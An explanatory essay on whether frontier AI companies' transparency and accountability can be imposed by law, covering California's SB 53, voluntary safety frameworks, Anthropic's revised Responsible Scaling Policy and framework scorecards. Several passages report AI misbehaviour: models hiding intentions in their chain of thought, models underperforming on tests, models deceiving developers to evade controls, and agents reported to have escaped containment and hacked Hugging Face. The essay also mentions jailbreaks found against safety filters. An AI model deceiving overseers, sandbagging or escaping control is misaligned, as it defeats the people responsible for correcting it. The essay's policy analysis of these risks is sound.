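# Can Transparency and Accountability at Frontier AI Companies Be Imposed by Law, or Must They Come from Within?

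## What do frontier AI companies know that outsiders do not?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. At the end of 2026, it includes the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Few others can, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most firms that sell AI products build on another company's model. Governments worry that frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape their developers' control. The companies hold most of the evidence about how serious these dangers are. Some people think the law must force them to share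 that evidence and answer for it, while others think openness has to come from the companies' own practices and people.

There is more than one way to draw the line around "frontier". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Legislators prefer a test that a company can apply before it starts training, so they count computation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. (The wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act.)

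The computing threshold of 10^26 operations has quickly become dated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (BackslashN, 2026), called this bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring computation. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but it must publish release reports only for models above the threshold.

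### What stays inside the company

Testing is the clearest example of what companies know and outsiders do not. Before releasing a model, staff test it for dangerous abilities, and they know which tests they ran, which they abandoned and how the score changed when they allowed more attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risk, also lists training data and the safety problems that arose during development among the things that developers know and policymakers often do not. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model to find out because training costs too much.

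AI companies rarely publish even basic measurements. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text, lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data".

Training also goes wrong in ways that may leave little trace in the product. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and developers can read it for signs of deceit. Many companies say that they avoid putting much training pressure on it. OpenAI research cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model under such pressure may learn to hide its intentions. Several companies have nonetheless reported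 training on the chain of thought by accident, according to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post by someone at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Outsiders know of these accidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model inside its own organisation, with or without a public release. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A model that only employees use produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out. It may also run with fewer restraints. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may give a model access to the company's code or let it start training runs. These models can be well ahead of anything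 on sale. Anthropic, for instance, used its Mythos model widely in-house while still developing it, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

Security is hard to judge from outside for a similar reason. Charnock and colleagues note that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He could do this because Anthropic gave him access. Outsiders may also miss internal dissent, since a published conclusion need not record who objected to it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

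Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since details of a biological test could help an attacker and details of training could help a rival. But the company usually decides how much information those reasons cover. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported the main finding, which was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers could see little of the basis for METR's conclusions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

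Even a candid company could not answer every question about its models. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models did worse on tests than they could have. A company may therefore make a mistaken safety claim out of ignorance rather than to conceal something, and disclosure helps correct such a mistake only if an outsider can spot what the company missed.

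### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means outsiders can learn what a company knows and does. Accountability means the company must justify its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A company can have either without the other.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report of September 2026 describes misuse that the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) call such reports part of Anthropic's approach to corporate accountability. They also ask for whom companies should publish, and which decisions the information should serve. The threat report provides transparency but very little accountability. Readers learn a good deal from it, but nobody has to act on it, and no reader can make Anthropic explain a case that it left out.

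California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company breaks the law if it sends a materially false summary, but the act exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the public may never read them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have confidentially given the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of the filters that screen their models' inputs and outputs, so that the institutes could test them. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found ways to defeat the filters, including "universal jailbreaks" that work across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This was real scrutiny, but the testers could only advise, so the companies acted on the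 findings by choice.

### One safety claim, from the test to the public document

A safety framework is a public document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The promised precautions begin when a model reaches set levels of ability, called capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework, for example, has two. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for it. A model at "Critical" could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises to halt development until its protections meet a higher standard. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

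An invented case shows how these fit together. Suppose a company's framework promises to add filters, monitoring and tighter security if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The company sets the threshold at a score of 60% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. It has just trained a model, M, and will eventually tell the public that M needs no extra safeguards.

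The evaluation team goes first. M scores 54% with one attempt at each question and 63% with ten attempts, counting the best answer. The framework doesn't specify how many attempts to allow. At this point, only the team and any government or private testers the company has invited can check the result.

The team's leader then writes a memo arguing that 54% is the right figure, because a novice could not tell which of ten answers was correct. The argument is decent, but a biologist on the team rejects it because a novice could try several of the answers in turn. Colleagues who can open the memo can weigh the dispute, and so could an auditor with the right to read internal documents and interview staff, but nobody else knows the dispute exists.

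Executives receive one line of the memo: M is below the threshold. Extra safeguards would delay a launch planned for the following week and hinder legitimate biologists, some of whom are customers. The executives approve the release. The board could ask for the whole memo, but it doesn't know that it should. Nobody outside the company has to agree to the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

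Finally, the company publishes the system card, which reports the 54% and states that M did not reach the threshold and needs no extra safeguards. Anyone can compare the card with the framework and find them consistent. They can also test M after its release, but only the public version, which has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Neither document mentions the 63% or the biologist's objection. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A state lawyer would need the memo to judge whether that exception covers the company's statement.

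A milder form of this problem has already occurred. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who studied the biological tests OpenAI published for its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

### From private practice to prior permission

"Inside" and "outside" are the ends of a range. The table shows how model M would fare at six points along it.

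| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | What it means for model M |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice | The company, for its own use | Outsiders do not know that the 60% threshold exists |
| Published promise | The company, in public | Readers can compare the card with the framework, and complain |
| Promise enforceable by law | The company writes the promise; the state can penalise a breach | A state lawyer can ask whether the company kept to its own framework, which is silent on repeated attempts |
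| Content prescribed by law | The state | The law can require the company to report the ten-attempt score |
| Outside audit | The company, the state or an industry body, depending on the scheme | An auditor reads the memo and interviews the biologist |
| Permission before release | The state | M stays unreleased until a regulator accepts the evidence |

Actual rules mix these approaches. SB 53 requires each large developer to write a safety framework and comply with it, which makes the company's promises legally binding but lets the company decide most of the substance. Some companies meet such a duty with a separate document, called a compliance framework. The act also lists a few things that the report accompanying a new model must contain. Rules can be much more specific than this. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of building codes, which set the maximum height of a stair at 7.5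 inches. At the strictest end, drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the American regulator before and during testing. Kwon and Casper draw the comparison between drugs and AI.

Audits can be required by law or arranged by the companies themselves. An audit is a form of independent verification in which a body that the company does not control examines its safety claims. METR did its work at Anthropic by invitation. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body that would test models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

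### The two positions

Supporters of mandates argue that a company should not be the only judge of evidence against its own product. They also argue that commercial pressure favours the company that discloses least, so only a rule binding all companies will produce disclosures that outsiders can compare and trust. California's legislature took this view in SB 53, which acknowledged that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily but found that their reporting was not all consistent or sufficient. It declared: "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already argued that frontier models would require government involvement. In September 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure in Congress that would have the Federal Trade Commission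 enforce disclosure. Anthropic, one of the companies being regulated, also proposes transparency requirements in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*.

The opposing argument starts from the memo. A law can compel a company to produce a document, but it cannot make a tester search hard for problems, and it may discourage her from searching, because a damaging result becomes evidence against her employer. Companies will then write what their lawyers can defend. This is called performative compliance, which means meeting a rule's formal requirements without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. On this view, the evidence exists only because people inside the company wanted to know, and their freedom to find out and speak is what needs protecting.

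It is harder to name someone who fully holds that position. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, comes close. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, he welcomes a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a path to self-regulation, but he does not base his case on the danger of paperwork. Some people who want more outside scrutiny also worry about paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Companies can also give guarded, official answers when no law requires them to respond. When METR sent companies a questionnaire for a voluntary risk assessment, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and METR received what Planned Obsolescence called "a Very Official Response".

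SB 53 takes ideas from both camps. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the approach behind it, in which companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. The act relies more on trust than on verification. Kwon and Casper examined its provisions on internal deployment and found that the state receives summaries of risk without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them.

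## What did companies disclose when disclosure was voluntary?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky had worked out the idea with METR that year, and later joined Anthropic and led a rewrite of the policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that the plan never depended on ironclad promises. He expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set in public, and he hoped lawmakers would later build on what companies already did.

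OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments persuaded most of the leading developers to sign voluntary commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk it would find intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

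*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that kept their promise to publish a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Some published close to the deadline, and xAI had only a draft in February 2025, which it finished in August. Six other signatories had not published a framework by the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

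System cards were less dependable. Google gave users Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. The worst case was xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card despite having promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's scores on tests of hacking ability exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework, which it published a month later.

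### Measuring what the companies published

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed what each framework commits its company to do. They drew up 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and scored every framework on each one, from 0% for a matter the company did not mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. The wording "we will" earned a higher score than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

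Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, scored 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

Those low scores measure a young industry against practices that older ones took decades to develop. It is fairer to compare the companies with each other. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best company on each criterion. They called this the peer ceiling, and it was 54%, three times the median.

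| Area of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification (which risks to look for) | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis (how much risk is too much) | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Some of the gaps directly concern openness. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without suppression. None reached 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

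These scores rate a company's published framework, so a careful company can score badly because its framework is thin, and a company can score well on promises it ignores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and point out that outsiders cannot tell them apart without independent audits. They also found that companies outside the five leading developers earned 16 of the 65 best scores. Perhaps the leaders could learn from these companies, or perhaps these companies find it easier to promise a lot because their models are not yet dangerous enough for the promises to be tested.

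*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the other main measurement, and it is broader. It is the third edition of an academic project that scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the third edition added harder questions and included secretive companies such as xAI for the first time. Even so, the 2024 improvement did not extend to the new questions or the newly scored companies.

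Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. The index's researchers suggest that these companies have a reason to avoid a bad score but little reason to earn a very good one. AI21 Labs, a much smaller developer, raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged with the researchers also scored considerably higher. Companies can therefore be more open on many of the index's questions if they choose to be.

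### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, rewrote it soon afterwards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do.

The difference is clearest for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security strong enough to keep the best-resourced attackers from stealing such a model, and a strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results. It adds that no effort of its own can guarantee the safety of AI this advanced without others.

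*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the changes. Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It moved protection against theft by hostile states from its commitments to its recommendations. It also dropped a promise to make an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. It kept the safeguards it already had in place.

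The old promise was weaker than it sounded. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A later version widened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, so the promise came to depend on what competitors did.

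Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Its policy describes a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME that he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor repeated in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

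In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged the strongest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "currently not possible".

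In the angriest reply to Karnofsky's post, a commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had urged critics to hold it to the thresholds. The commenter had also warned employees that no company would be able to withstand state-backed hackers any time soon and that Anthropic would end up changing the standard, but they dismissed this. The commenter conceded that the text had always allowed revision, but said that people who predicted Anthropic would revise it were often insulted.

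Karnofsky accepts part of the charge. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he thinks people should judge a revision on its merits rather than treat any loosening as dishonourable. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came round to it. They would rather a company were honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also think that if, as Anthropic argues, only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pressing harder for regulation.

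The commenter has the stronger argument about trust. Outsiders had relied on the pause as a commitment, and Anthropic's own leadership decided to withdraw it. The company did so openly and gave its reasons at length, but explaining the decision did not restore the protection people thought they had. Some other companies have been less open about their changes. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced the names of three councils that oversaw safety decisions with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change.

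### When a finding carries its own penalty

Karnofsky gives another reason for the rewrite, one that applies well beyond Anthropic. Under the old policy, Anthropic's staff had to decide whether a model had crossed certain lines, such as being able to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme or to speed up AI research dramatically. If they decided it had, the policy would require safeguards that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build in time, so the company would have to stop or slow down, perhaps for years.

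The evidence was ambiguous, and the people weighing it knew that one answer would do their employer enormous damage. In Karnofsky's view, that answer would also bring the public little benefit, since other developers would carry on. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself and believes staff will find it easier to be honest in a report that has no such consequence.

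This testimony comes from one person, who had pushed for the change for a year and had every reason to present it well. But it is also testimony against interest, because he admits that his employer made safety judgements under strain, and the mechanism he describes is an ordinary one. It arises when a company judges itself, the evidence allows more than one answer, and one of those answers would seriously hurt the company. A law can create these conditions just as well as a voluntary policy can. A statute that required a company to stop if it found its model dangerous would put the same pressure on the same staff, and would add the threat of fines.

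Anthropic's record gives the argument some support. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make biological weapons, so it activated the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Those safeguards were demanding but affordable. Crossing another threshold, for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job, would have been more expensive. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its log of policy updates that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks after the determination, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. This sequence is what one would expect if cost had swayed the judgement, though it doesn't prove that it did.

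The explanation of the problem is more convincing than the solution. Along with version 3.0, Anthropic published the first of its new Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. A worrying conclusion no longer carried a penalty, but the report still concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to additional non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The risk may well have been low, but rewriting a policy could not remove Anthropic's other reasons to prefer good news, including customers, investors and regulators.

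A better remedy is Anthropic's promise to report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It made this promise because it didn't want to rely only on a subjective judgement about the research threshold. The duty applies whether or not anyone finds the model dangerous, so staff gain much less by finding it safe, though the company can still write a bland report. Legislators can likewise tie duties to facts that are hard to argue about, such as the amount of computation used in training or the date of a release.

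A law, unlike a company's promise, can also bind every developer. Part of the pressure Karnofsky felt came from his belief that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. If a rule required every developer to stop at the same point, a finding of danger would at least bring some safety, and rivals could not take the market by continuing. A pause would still hurt the company, so someone outside it would still need to check the finding.

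### What the companies did well on their own

Companies broke some of their voluntary promises, but the promises also led to safety work. Karnofsky's best example is the filters Anthropic built to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The filters had to work inside Anthropic's products without annoying too many customers. Partners who sold access to the models had to run them too, and someone had to rule on requests for exemptions. This work needed people from many departments who had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed it without a public goal that everyone knew the leadership supported. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The commenter under his post doubts that it was, and estimates that about ten hours of work can still get past the defences of almost any model.

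Explaining decisions in writing also changed behaviour inside Anthropic. When the company switched on the new safeguards in 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. According to Karnofsky, when staff later considered weakening a filter, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. No inspector was involved, and it helped that the people who understood the filters wrote the report.

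Companies can also correct their own rules quickly. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between February and July 2026, and the changelog in the July version describes each revision. For several versions, Anthropic also published a copy with every change marked. One revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic alongside its board, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report. A legislature would have needed years to make four amendments. But companies can also weaken their rules quickly. The July version guarantees access to a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

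Some of Anthropic's disclosures were against its interest. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, including taking the best of several attempts. The result for the invented model M depended on that same technique. Outsiders learned of the omission because Anthropic disclosed it.

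Anthropic also shared non-public information with outside evaluators. In October 2025, before California's law took effect, it gave METR an unredacted draft of a risk report and answered follow-up questions with further non-public evidence. METR (2025) judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. Anthropic did the same with its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in giving METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, METR had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind, and it could publish its criticism of Anthropic's reasoning on automated research.

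But the company still decides when outside review happens. Version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers cannot judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition, and its own officers or overseers decide on the second. Karnofsky attributes this caution to the novelty of the practice. He says that an outside reviewer gains great credibility from seeing secret material, and that the company has little recourse if the reviewer is unreasonable. The Trust had its new power to ask for a review by the time of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not used it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted this in *Anthropic Risk Report* and thought the Trust should ask for a review next time.

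### Competition, lack of will or immature science?

Competition explains some of the weak spots well. A pause is expensive, a rival can profit from it, and most of the safety benefit disappears if the rival carries on. The same is true of security measures strict enough to slow a company's research. Several frameworks therefore judge danger relative to what other companies are doing. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allowed the company to justify a release partly by how little risk the release added relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Stelling and colleagues report the worry that, under such clauses, each company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest.

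Anthropic and Karnofsky disagree, however, about what kind of competition this is. Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem, which suggests that developers would all be careful if each could trust the others. Karnofsky doubts that. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so better assurances among the companies would not help much. If he is right, only a binding rule would change those companies' conduct. He comes close to accepting this when he writes that regulators might react to version 3.0 by concluding that "We can't leave this up to the companies", a conclusion he considers true.

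Other failures stem from immature science, and companies would have to develop new methods to do better. Nobody knows how to measure precisely the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, which helps explain why companies don't state how much risk they accept. In the table above, even the industry's best practices combined score only 39% on risk analysis. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, and the frameworks mostly described research directions instead of protections.

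Neither explanation covers governance, where the typical company falls furthest short of the best available practice. Banks have long had risk officers, audit functions and board risk committees. Stelling and colleagues call this an adoption problem, because the practices exist but most AI companies have not adopted them, at least on paper. An internal auditor does not slow down training the way a pause does. None of the twelve companies promised not to suppress an outside evaluator's findings, though such a promise requires no scientific advance. Fear of helping a competitor might justify redacting a technical detail in the evaluator's report, but it can hardly justify keeping the right to suppress the report itself.

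Lack of will best explains these gaps, though "will" may be too strong a word, since nobody at the company was responsible for them. They are also the gaps that a legislator could most easily close, because the remedy already exists and a company can adopt it without waiting for its rivals. Karnofsky, however, does not believe that a framework can make a company careful if nobody there values safety, and he says that policies like his get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously.

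## What do the laws require, and what do they leave to the companies?

Legislators built their rules for frontier AI on the companies' voluntary safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own safety rules, publish them, follow them and not lie about them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this. Under the EU Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, companies also write their own rules, but they send them to a regulator.

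### Rules that companies write for themselves

*Management-Based Regulation*, a 2003 article by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, described this way of regulating before it was applied to AI. A government that wants safer factories can prescribe equipment, or it can limit accidents and let each firm decide how to stay under the limit. Under management-based regulation, it instead requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and carry it out. A food processor, for example, has to work out where contamination could enter its production line and set controls at those points.

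Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited industries where the regulator cannot easily measure results and the firms differ too much for one set of instructions. Frontier AI fits the first condition well, since nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. It fits the second less well, because a handful of companies train broadly similar models. The main obstacle to common instructions is how fast the methods change.

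Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a similar approach, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their scheme, each firm drafts its own rules, a public regulator approves the draft or sends it back, and the state can punish the firm for breaking the approved rules. SB 53 also has companies write their own frameworks and lets the state punish them for violations, but it doesn't require any official to approve a framework as adequate.

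California arrived at this design after a stricter one failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and then convened experts to propose a policy, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before they began training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The experts' report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presented SB 53 as building on it.

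Singer and colleagues explain in their Carnegie study that policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. A law that makes companies produce evidence helps with this dilemma, because lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules later. The study comes from people close to the law, as Singer also worked on the California report and one of the study's contributors now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

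According to the same committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own rules. The final act does not require audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. Singer and colleagues themselves call SB 53 a first step and say that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

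### SB 53, duty by duty

The act puts some duties on every frontier developer, but most of the demanding ones apply only to large frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. Its civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of both groups. The department can only recommend, so the legislature would have to amend the act to replace the dated computing threshold.

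All the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. A frontier model would have to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm that builds up slowly across millions of users.

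**The framework.** A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, which AGORA's copy of the act lists. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the precautions it applies
- how it reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house
- its use of outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights
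- how it responds to incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens
- the risks of internal use, including a model getting round oversight

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Google DeepMind would have had to publish a reason for deleting the names of its safety councils in 2025 if this duty had been in force and the change had counted as material. But the act doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification, which the developer can publish after the change has taken effect.

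Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents are undemanding: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card. The main gain is in timing, because a large developer that released a model above the threshold and published the card three weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law.

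**Incident reports.** Developers have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
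- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can qualify only as deception of the developer. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce early evidence, because the small failures that come before a disaster are the ones regulators most need to hear about. (California does have other ways to respond to such events. In November 2026 the Attorney General sued OpenAI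 over cybersecurity incidents, as his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced.)

**False statements and redactions.** No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The act doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether a redaction was necessary.

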